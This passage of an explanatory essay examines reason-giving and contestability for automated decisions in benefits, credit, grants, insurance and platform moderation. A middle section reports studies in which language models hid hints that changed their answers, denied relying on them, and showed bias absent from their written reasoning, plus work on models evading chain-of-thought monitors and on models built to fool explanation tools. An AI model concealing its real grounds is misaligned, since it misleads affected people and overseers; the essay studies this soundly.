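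Institutions can also reduce automation bias by making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simply adding explanations did, but participants liked them less. Recchia and colleagues' finding that people improved when they read arguments for both answers supports the same idea, since those arguments also made people consider that the model might be wrong. The Danish recruiters, however, got their best results when they saw the algorithm's list first and then did a search of their own, so the independent work may matter more than when it happens. In either order, that work takes up much of the time the institution hoped to save.

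Reviewers need time, since nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Earlier research that Recchia and colleagues cite found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about, and the Danish recruiters produced fairer lists when they deliberated more. But participants in the online research study had time to investigate and still became more confident in wrong answers. These findings don't establish how many minutes a reviewer needs, which is bound to differ between an essay and a spinal scan.

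An institution can't tell whether any of these measures work unless it checks the cases in which the reviewer and the system agreed. In the benefits example, officers approved 9,710 findings, 400 of which were wrong. Checking only overrides would uncover none of these errors, and appeals would uncover only those that claimants pursued. A second team examining a random sample of 500 approved findings from scratch would expect to find about 21 errors. The office could also slip in some cases it knows to be wrong and count how many its officers catch. The argument for such audits is mainly arithmetical, because little experimental evidence shows whether they make reviewers more careful. CMS's audits of WISeR could provide some if the agency published the results.

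Suppose an audit shows that review has raised the office's errors from 500 to 590. If the system can flag its 1,000 least certain findings, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors, the officers could review only those. At their old rates they would catch 60 errors and wrongly overturn 14 of the 700 correct findings, leaving 454 errors in total. They would also have ten times as long for each case. The other 9,000 findings would take effect without anyone reading them, and in the EU the office would need a legal basis for automating them.

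## Must reasons be given, and are an AI's reasons the real ones?

A finding can change someone's status even if nobody gives a reason for it. An umpire doesn't have to explain why a batsman is out, and a jury can convict without giving reasons. When courts and legislators require institutions to give reasons, they do so because other people can use them. Reasons matter most when an output takes effect without anyone reading it.

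In the earlier example, a benefits claimant's employer reported two paydays in one month. If the office tells her only that she is "not entitled", she has to guess whether the problem is her address, her savings or her earnings. If it tells her that she earned 2,800 in March, she can see the mistake and object. If the reason is savings of 9,000, and she does have that much, she can avoid a pointless appeal. A tribunal can also compare the stated reason with the file and the regulations.

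Giving reasons also commits the institution. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. An office that refuses one person because her average earnings were over 1,600 has committed itself, at least provisionally, to refusing others in the same position. If it later pays someone who earned just as much, she can ask what the difference was, because she knows why she was refused.

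*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes explanations that justify using a model at all from those that help a person challenge a past decision or get a better one in future. A benefits office might justify its system to the public by showing that 95% of its findings are correct. But a refused claimant needs to know whether the finding in her case is one of the 5% that are wrong, and she can't learn that from the accuracy rate.

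### Held to the grounds it gave

An American agency has to defend a decision in court on the grounds it gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. The Commission relied on earlier court decisions about the duties managers owe to shareholders. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the refusal, and it would not uphold the refusal on grounds the Commission hadn't given.

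The Commission took the case back and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the Court upheld that order. Winning under *Chenery* may therefore get someone only a second refusal with better reasons. But the rule still limits how an agency can defend a refusal in court. If an agency refuses a benefit because of a claimant's earnings, and she proves in court that the figure is wrong, the agency's lawyers can't defend the refusal by pointing out that her savings were also too high. The agency itself has to decide the claim again, and she gets a chance to answer the new ground.

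Language models expose a gap in this protection. *Chenery* guards against lawyers defending a decision in court with a justification they came up with months later. But a model can write a justification within a second of producing a refusal, putting it on record long before anyone sues. If an authorised official adopts those reasons, the agency has given its grounds on time, even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

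Judges may also find such reasons hard to fault. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts came to rely on records, reasons and disclosure because these let them review expert agencies without sharing their expertise. When judges do examine the substance of a decision, they often consider whether it is plausible rather than correct. Language models are very good at writing plausible prose, so a plausibility test is weak protection against a bad rationale. Federal agencies already use AI widely, reporting 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory and designating 445 of them "high-impact". But Caputo also thinks AI could help courts and the public examine large records and find the assumptions on which a decision depends.

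### The ten-euro phone contract

EU law comes closer to requiring the real reason. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy.

CK asked how. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score indicating very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained itself properly. CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She challenged that decision, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's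 list covered the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice held that someone in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an agency can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated. The court suggested that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough. The agency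 also had to account for the difference between the good score it had shown her and the bad one that lost her the contract.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, one that matches what produced the output, rather than a plausible account composed afterwards. Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was concise and easy to understand, but the Vienna court read the evidence as showing that it did not describe the assessment the phone company received. The court also worried that any company could give false explanations if people had no way to check them.

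The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that regards part of the explanation as a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with EU law. This lets someone outside the company compare the simple explanation with the system behind it. But it depends on a refused customer being willing to litigate over a ten-euro contract, and this ruling came more than five years after CK's first court victory.

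The two halves of the court's test are somewhat in tension. A model that combines hundreds of inputs may have no short description that is also complete, so any explanation a customer can read will leave things out. An agency could meet the standard by naming the few inputs that mattered most in her case, provided it knew which ones they were.

### Notices for takedowns and for AI-assisted decisions

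Article 17 of the Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to give reasons since 2023, and other platforms since February 2024. The duty covers removals, demotions, suspended payments and closed accounts, whether software or a person made the decision. The platform's notice to the user must state the facts it relied on, the law or term of service the user broke, and why the content broke it. It must also disclose any use of automation in finding the content or making the decision, and tell the user how to seek redress. The duty has exceptions, including one for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

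The notice has to be as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow. In 2023 X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, hard to find through search. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in July 2024 that X had broken Article 17 by not giving him a sufficiently specific statement of reasons.

Even a specific notice can omit the real reason for an automated takedown. Suppose a classifier gives a genuine handbag a score of 0.97 for "counterfeit goods" because the seller photographed it on a patterned carpet that appears in many counterfeiters' listings. The platform tells her that software flagged the listing under its rule on counterfeits. This is accurate, but she will probably send in her receipt without learning about the carpet, and her next listing may be removed for the same reason. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to explain why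 it considers the handbag counterfeit, but not how the classifier reached its score.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a human makes with AI's help. It applies when an institution bases a legally or similarly significant decision on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of uses, and the affected person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An examiner who accepts four hundred AI-drafted marks in an hour would have to disclose that a model drafted them, which candidates couldn't tell from their certificates. The right will probably matter little before December 2027, when the Act's main rules for such systems begin to apply. It doesn't cover takedowns, or diagnoses by AI medical devices,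 which the Act regulates under a separate list.

### Houston's teachers

A person can know the reason for a decision and still be unable to use it. Houston's school district used EVAAS, a program from SAS Institute, to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in tests. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The teachers' union and several of its members sued.

Teachers knew their scores, so in one sense they knew why the district thought them ineffective. But SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had. The district did not check the scores itself. It had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the whole analysis, which would cost money and might change everyone else's scores.

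In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He pointed out that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to faulty code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. He dismissed a separate claim that the scores were so inaccurate that using them was irrational, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The teachers had not proved that any score was wrong, but the district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

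Judge Smith decided that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the Houston district might have to give up its policy. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court left both the trade secret and the sentence in place. The European approach of showing the secret to a judge is better for someone who wants to know whether her own score is right. The Houston approach is simpler to carry out, because nobody has to understand the code, and it pressures institutions to buy systems they can explain.

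### Four explanations of one refusal

Whether an AI system can meet these duties depends on the kind of explanation it can give. The benefits office could explain in four ways why it refused the claimant with two paydays, whose average earnings are actually below the limit. The second explanation applies only if the office uses a statistical model instead of a rule engine.

| Explanation | Where it comes from | What the claimant might read |
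|---|---|---|
| **Rule trace** | The engine logs each condition as it tests it | "Resident: yes. Savings 3,200, limit 6,000: passed. Earnings reported in March 2,800, limit 1,600: failed." |
| **Feature-based explanation** | A second program estimates how far each input moved the model's score | "Your earnings raised your score by 0.39, and a recent change of address raised it by 0.14." |
| **Counterfactual explanation** | A second program searches for a small change in the input that would reverse the result | "You would have qualified if your reported earnings had been below 1,600." |
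| **Language model's written rationale** | A language model writes it from the file and the regulations | "Your average monthly earnings are above the limit of 1,600, so you do not meet the income condition." |

Only the rule trace shows the programmer's mistake, testing one month's earnings instead of the average. The trace is faithful because the same steps that produced the refusal also produced the log. It needs enough detail, since she would have learned nothing from "condition 3 failed". It is available only for systems that apply explicit conditions, because a neural network that reads the whole file has no list of conditions to print.

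SHAP is a widely used feature-based method for statistical models. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the office's model uses two inputs, earnings and change of address, to estimate the chance that a claimant is ineligible, and the office refuses any claim that scores above 0.8. The average score across all claimants is 0.30. One claimant's score would be 0.65 based only on her earnings and 0.40 based only on her change of address, and it is 0.83 based on both. Adding her earnings first raises the score by 0.35, and adding them second raises it by 0.43. SHAP assigns earnings the average of these two increases, 0.39. It assigns the change of address the average of 0.10 and 0.18, which is 0.14. The two contributions add up to 0.53, the difference between her score and the average score. With more inputs, the method averages over every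 order in which they could be added.

The claimant learns from this that her earnings mattered most, but not that the figure covers two paydays, or that a recent move has no place in the regulations, though she might work out the latter herself. The numbers also depend on how the method simulates a model that has only some of the inputs. It usually fills in the rest from other people's files, which can produce combinations that no real claimant has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by building models that discriminated by race on real cases but used harmless factors on the artificial ones. The explanations often failed to show race as the main factor. An institution could hide its real criterion in the same way.

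Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce, and an office can generate them without examining the model's internals. Huang and Grote note that they are also intuitive, since children begin to reason about how the past might have gone differently somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. The counterfactual in the table is true of the office's program, but the claimant can learn from it only where the line is, not that the office drew it in the wrong place. It works better as recourse, which is advice on what a person could change about herself to get a different decision, assuming the present one is correct. Here that advice would be harmful, because she might cut her hours to get under 1,600 when she already qualified. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

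The language model's rationale is the most readable of the four and the only one that is false. The model wrote it from the regulations, which refer to average earnings, so it described the test that the office should have applied. A tribunal that read it would find the right rule and a clear conclusion, and might not look for the bug. Given the rule trace, a model could have written an equally clear letter that was accurate. The danger comes from asking a model to justify a result without giving it the record of how that result was reached.

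### Does a model's stated reasoning match what drove its answer?

The office in that example used a rule engine to decide and a language model to write the letter. If the language model also makes the decision, it might be able to report the actual reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by changing a detail in the question, checking whether the answer changes, and then looking for that detail in the reasoning.

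In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models disclose hints that change their answers to multiple-choice questions. They added six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. Among the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a refused claimant should not take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

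*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the names on CVs to suggest different races and genders. When the instructions included realistic details about the company and how selective it was, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. A rejected applicant who received that reasoning would have read about his experience and qualifications, and might have found nothing to dispute.

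Other experiments found much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave models ordinary comparison questions without planted hints, asking in effect whether X is larger than Y and then whether Y is larger than X. A model that argues for "yes" both times presumably settled on the answer before finding the arguments. Among the models tested, this pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

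Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did badly on one test and very well on the other, but the tests measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted how often the model failed to mention a hint, looking only at cases in which the hint had changed its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues estimated how often one visible kind of rationalisation appears in answers to ordinary questions. An office might rarely see a problem if its files contained nothing that swayed the model improperly. But if a file did, for example in a previous caseworker's hostile note, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the office couldn't count on the model to mention it. All these models have since been superseded, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

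Asking a model directly what influenced its answer doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the hint experiments by asking models to reflect on any unusual content in the question. Models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers, even when the instructions permitted them to use the hints. "Lie" may be too strong, since a model could give a false denial if it has no access to what influenced its answer.

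Research on the internal workings of models supports that more charitable reading. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding six and nine and carrying the one. The model did not compute the sum that way, but the method it described is a valid proof that the answer is 95.

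A model's stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach its answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models hints that were too complicated to use without working through them in writing. The models then generally revealed in their reasoning that they were using the hints. A twelve-step eligibility calculation may therefore leave a more trustworthy record than a one-line judgement that an applicant has not made "reasonable efforts" to find work, which a model could reach without writing anything down.

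An institution can also run the experimenters' test itself. A benefits office could copy a thousand files, change only the claimants' names or nationalities, and count how many decisions change. This would reveal an improper influence even if all the stated reasons looked sound. But it would catch only influences that someone thought to test for, and few people would think to test for a detail like the carpet under a handbag.

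### The cancelled humanities grants

In the best-documented case of a US agency using a chatbot to help withdraw funding, the main problem was the criterion officials chose. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars and institutions, in letters that referred generally to its changed priorities. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) described using ChatGPT and keywords related to diversity, equity and inclusion to make the cuts, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

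On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in a 143-page decision that the mass termination was "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires, and without legal effect", according to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs. (An ultra vires act exceeds the powers of whoever performs it.) She ordered the agency to reinstate the grants, worth more than $100 million, and barred the government from reallocating the money (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, 2026). In Austin's terms the cancellations had misfired, but scholars had still gone a year without the funding.

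According to ABC News, the judge found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. A chatbot that flagged a project because it concerned, say, the history of Black writers, and said so, would have given a faithful explanation that helped the grantee show the cancellation was illegal. The letters about changed priorities gave her no such evidence. Grantees benefited from learning how the selection had really worked, including the part people played in it.

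### Officials' reasons are often composed afterwards too

Critics of a right to explanation, whose arguments Huang and Grote summarise, object that it holds algorithms to a standard that traditional institutions don't meet. There is good evidence that they don't. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes experiments in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when asked, much as the models denied using a hint.

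American law largely accepts that officials' stated reasons may not record their thinking. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision. Under *Chenery*, an agency has to adopt a sufficient ground when it decides and stand by it, and judges don't usually investigate whether that ground actually motivated the official. If this is all people can expect from a human, it seems unfair to reject a model's rationale because it doesn't describe the model's inner workings.

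The objection succeeds where someone can check the reason without relying on whoever gave it. The schoolroom method proves that 36 and 59 make 95, however the model added them. Likewise, if an official confirms from payslips that a claimant's earnings average 1,900, the refusal is right even if a model first reached it by some other route. The objection is much weaker for grades on history essays. A capable model could argue persuasively for either a narrow pass or a narrow fail, so its rationale can't show a candidate why she failed while her neighbour passed. If the model was responding to her spelling of "colour", she has a complaint that she can't discover by reading the rationale.

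Courts can also expose an official's false reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. A model has no emails about its motives, but testers can give it the same file a thousand times, changing only the name, and see whether its decision changes. They can't do this with an official, so in that respect a model's real grounds are easier to uncover.

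Uncovering hidden influences on decisions matters more when many offices use the same model. An official with an odd prejudice affects the cases she handles, and her colleagues may not share it. If all of a country's benefits offices use one model, the same hidden influence could affect every claim, while each claimant receives a well-written letter that gives other reasons. In the EU, an office that fully automated its refusals would have to explain the procedure it actually applied, and it couldn't do so from the letters alone.

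## Can people contest automated decisions, and does it correct the errors?

The benefits claimant with two paydays in March could cut her hours to qualify, which is recourse, or contest the refusal by showing that she already qualifies. For the decision to be contestable, she needs evidence that it is wrong and someone with the authority to withdraw it.

Huang and Grote note that someone seeking recourse can cooperate with the institution, while someone contesting a decision is its adversary. A bank loses nothing by advising a rejected applicant to pay off her credit card, but helping her find a mistake in its decision could cost it money or expose it to a lawsuit.

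### One refused loan

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out which decisions people should be able to overturn by comparing the decision an institution makes with two decisions it could have made. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a cutoff of τ = 0.8. In the formulas below, a decision of 1 means "approve" and 0 means "refuse". An applicant, *i*, would repay (*y* = 1), but the bank refuses her because its records include a missed payment by someone else with the same name.

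| Decision | Formula | The applicant's loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Normatively correct** | d\*(i) = y | She would repay, so the bank should approve. |
| **Epistemically correct** | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Of people with her true income and payment history (x), 85% repay. The bank should approve. |
| **Actual** | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | From the bank's faulty record of her (x̃), its model estimates a chance of 0.72. The bank refuses. |

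"Normatively" here means judged by the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not that aim is good. "Epistemically" means judged by what the bank could have known from the facts it chose to consider. By both standards, the bank was wrong to refuse the applicant.

Now suppose that only 75% of people with her true income and payment history repay. The refusal would then be epistemically correct, even though she would have repaid. The bank knows that 75 of every 100 such people it refuses would have repaid, and it accepted that when it set the cutoff at 0.8. She could still object to the bank's policy by arguing that the cutoff is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues consider only mistakes about the facts.

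### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German dataset of 1,000 loans. It refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't make approval more likely, so she might take this as proof that the refusal was wrong.

The model refused her at 1,344 but approved her at 1,382, which proves that at least one of the decisions is wrong but not which one. Perhaps the bank should have approved her at 1,344, or perhaps it should refuse her at both amounts. Freiesleben and colleagues call her decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model decides wrongly for at least one set of inputs within a small distance of hers. The model in this example was deliberately crude. It was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so approving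 everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Better models may produce such inconsistencies less often, but an inconsistency still wouldn't prove which decision was wrong.

Two other common methods have similar limits. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's estimates for slightly altered versions of a file, to show whether each input raises or lowers the estimate. It can show that requesting a larger loan raises an applicant's estimated chance of repaying, but the estimates may be wrong even when every decision is right, because a model that gives someone a 0.95 chance instead of 0.85 still approves her. The other method, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision in similar cases. If those conditions conflict with a sound rule of thumb, some similar applicant has probably received the wrong decision, but not necessarily the one who is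 complaining.

Huang and Grote identify an exception. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have been offered an interview had he been white, he has grounds to contest the rejection even if the model predicted his performance correctly, because the employer wasn't allowed to use his race. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who exclude discrimination from their analysis.

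That counterfactual is hard to get. An employer could truthfully tell him that one more internship would have got him an interview, without mentioning his race. Checking one forbidden characteristic at a time may also miss discrimination, since an applicant might still be rejected if only her race or only her gender were different, but get an interview if she were a white man. Five such characteristics give 31 combinations to check. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

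### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence: wrong data, relevant facts that the model did not use, and equally good models that give different results for the person.

Models can disagree because training one involves arbitrary choices, such as the number that starts the computer's random selections. A bank that repeated the training 100 times could get models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about some applicants. Suppose 60 of them would refuse a particular applicant and 40 would approve her. One of those groups is wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller group's share of the models.

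This is a good reason for a human to look at her case, but a weaker reason to approve the loan. If refusing the loan is right, the 40 models that would have approved her are wrong.

Agreement among the models doesn't prove a decision is correct either, since all 100 learned from the same data. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and disagreement among models fits better in the first category.

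Showing that the data was wrong can be enough to overturn a decision. The refused applicant needs to see her record, prove that the missed payment isn't hers, and have the bank run the corrected record through its model. If the model now approves her, the bank can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model. The claimant with two paydays would need a record of the rules the system applied, because the figures in her file were correct.

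A sound model with sound data can still leave out a fact that changes the answer. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The model may be right about most vegans, but it has no good basis for its prediction about him. He can point this out only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected.

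Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that considering more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models are as accurate as the evidence allows. The proof works for a bank that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but can fail with a stricter cutoff. Suppose a bank with a cutoff of 0.8 lends to people who have a 0.81 chance of repaying. If new evidence splits them equally into people with chances of 0.79 and 0.83, the bank will refuse the first half, most of whom would have repaid. The conclusion still holds for someone the bank has already refused, because if new evidence raises her chance above 0.8, approving her is far more likely to be right than refusing her.

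They also argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this evidence when a decision is fully automated. The right to express a point of view would cover extra facts, and the duty to correct inaccurate data would support access to the record. They are less convincing when they claim that people may also test the model or learn how often equally good models disagree.

### How many patients appeal

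Some of the best figures on how often people contest decisions come from Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare and often require approval before treatment. Insurers use AI to review some approval requests, but the figures don't separate those from requests that only people reviewed.

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. That makes roughly 380,000 reversals, 91,000 denials upheld on appeal and 3.6 million that nobody appealed.

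KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a lower success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals, 67% in 2025, but this covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, so it doesn't establish that appeals have become harder to win. The rate was 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The difference may be because an independent body automatically reviews any denial that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which gives the insurer a reason to check carefully first. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so these percentages can't be used to calculate how many people won.

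The success of appeals also depends on the type of care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities and insurers reversed 95% of those. The reversal rate was 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association. But insurers denied only 12% of requests for nursing facilities, compared with 65% for long-term care hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

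The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objected that the inspector general had ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of such care (Becker's Payer Issues' *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*). Those variations may justify reviewing requests, but they don't explain why insurers reversed nearly all the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. Missing paperwork might explain some of the reversals. If a doctor forgets to attach a test result but sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right to deny the first request.

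### What the reversal rate leaves out

If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 10% of the denials, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the insurer corrects 80 denials and 920 stand. Patients appealed 20 of these and lost, and never appealed the other 900. A perfect appeals process would correct only 20 more denials, while doubling the share that patients appeal would correct another 80 at the same success rate.

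A high reversal rate also doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. In the next example, two offices have identical appeal statistics, and every appeal reaches the right result.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Successful appeals, all against wrong denials | 800 | 800 |
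| Failed appeals, all against correct denials | 200 | 200 |
| Reversal rate among appeals | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 200 | 7,200 |

In Office A, most people with a wrong denial recognise it and appeal, while in Office B only one in ten does. The 2024 Medicare Advantage figures don't show how many people with wrong denials appealed. If every appeal reached the right result, anywhere from 9% to 98% of the denials could have been wrong, because insurers reversed 9% on appeal and upheld about 2%, and nobody appealed the rest.

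The families of two patients who had died inferred too much from the reversal rate when they sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over software from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long patients will need care. They alleged that the software had an error rate of about 90%, based on how often appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. In the inspector general's data, insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth nursing-facility denials that were appealed. That is a good reason to investigate the denials that weren't appealed, but it doesn't show that 97% of those were wrong.

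A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate. For a 2022 study, the inspector general had experts review a sample of denials from one week in June 2019, and they found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that patients appealed. If 13% of the denials in 2024 were also wrong, that is about 530,000 denials, and the 380,000 reversals could have corrected up to 70% of them. Appeals would then be far more effective than in the example with 1,000 wrong denials. But if many reversals happened because missing paperwork arrived, appeals corrected a much smaller share.

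### Complaints about takedowns

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most platforms to run a free complaints system, which lets users in the EU contest a takedown without going to court. Under the text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the content didn't break the rules or that the user's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. Platforms can't decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

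In the Act's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in this way, according to the European Commission. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these, and the platforms report their own results. The rate was similar at Automattic, a smaller company, whose *Appeals by Reporters* covers Tumblr and lists 3,488 successful appeals by users and 3,935 unsuccessful ones. The largest platforms handled about 250,000 complaints a day in the second half of 2025, so some of the required human involvement may be as brief as the Cigna doctors' signatures.

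Users who are still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The platform pays most of the cost. The body's decision isn't binding, so it can find that a strike was wrong, but only the platform can remove the strike.

One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them within its remit. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could review the content. That figure includes complaints about posts that platforms had left up, where it disagreed 63% of the time. People contesting the removal of their own posts won 52% of the cases it reviewed, and people contesting account suspensions won 35%.

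Most users never got such a review. In 72% of its decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content within 30 days. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content for fewer than 150 of them. A default ruling doesn't establish whether the user broke the rules, and it may not restore the account.

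When a platform cooperates, the process can change someone's status. In March 2025, a Romanian user contested TikTok's suspension of their account for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post, and the Centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok then restored the post and removed the strike, as the Centre had recommended.

Platforms differ greatly in how often they comply. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from another body, User Rights, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Everyone who wrote the paper works either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, and both employers benefit if platforms take the system seriously,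 although the low figure for Meta does not reflect well on User Rights.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people need a credible way to have decisions reviewed even when a system is accurate, because they judge an authority partly by whether they can challenge it. On this view, appeals are worth having even if they correct few errors. But a review that a platform can ignore is not very credible, and a polite, well-run process could also lead people to accept wrong decisions.

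### Students accused by AI detectors

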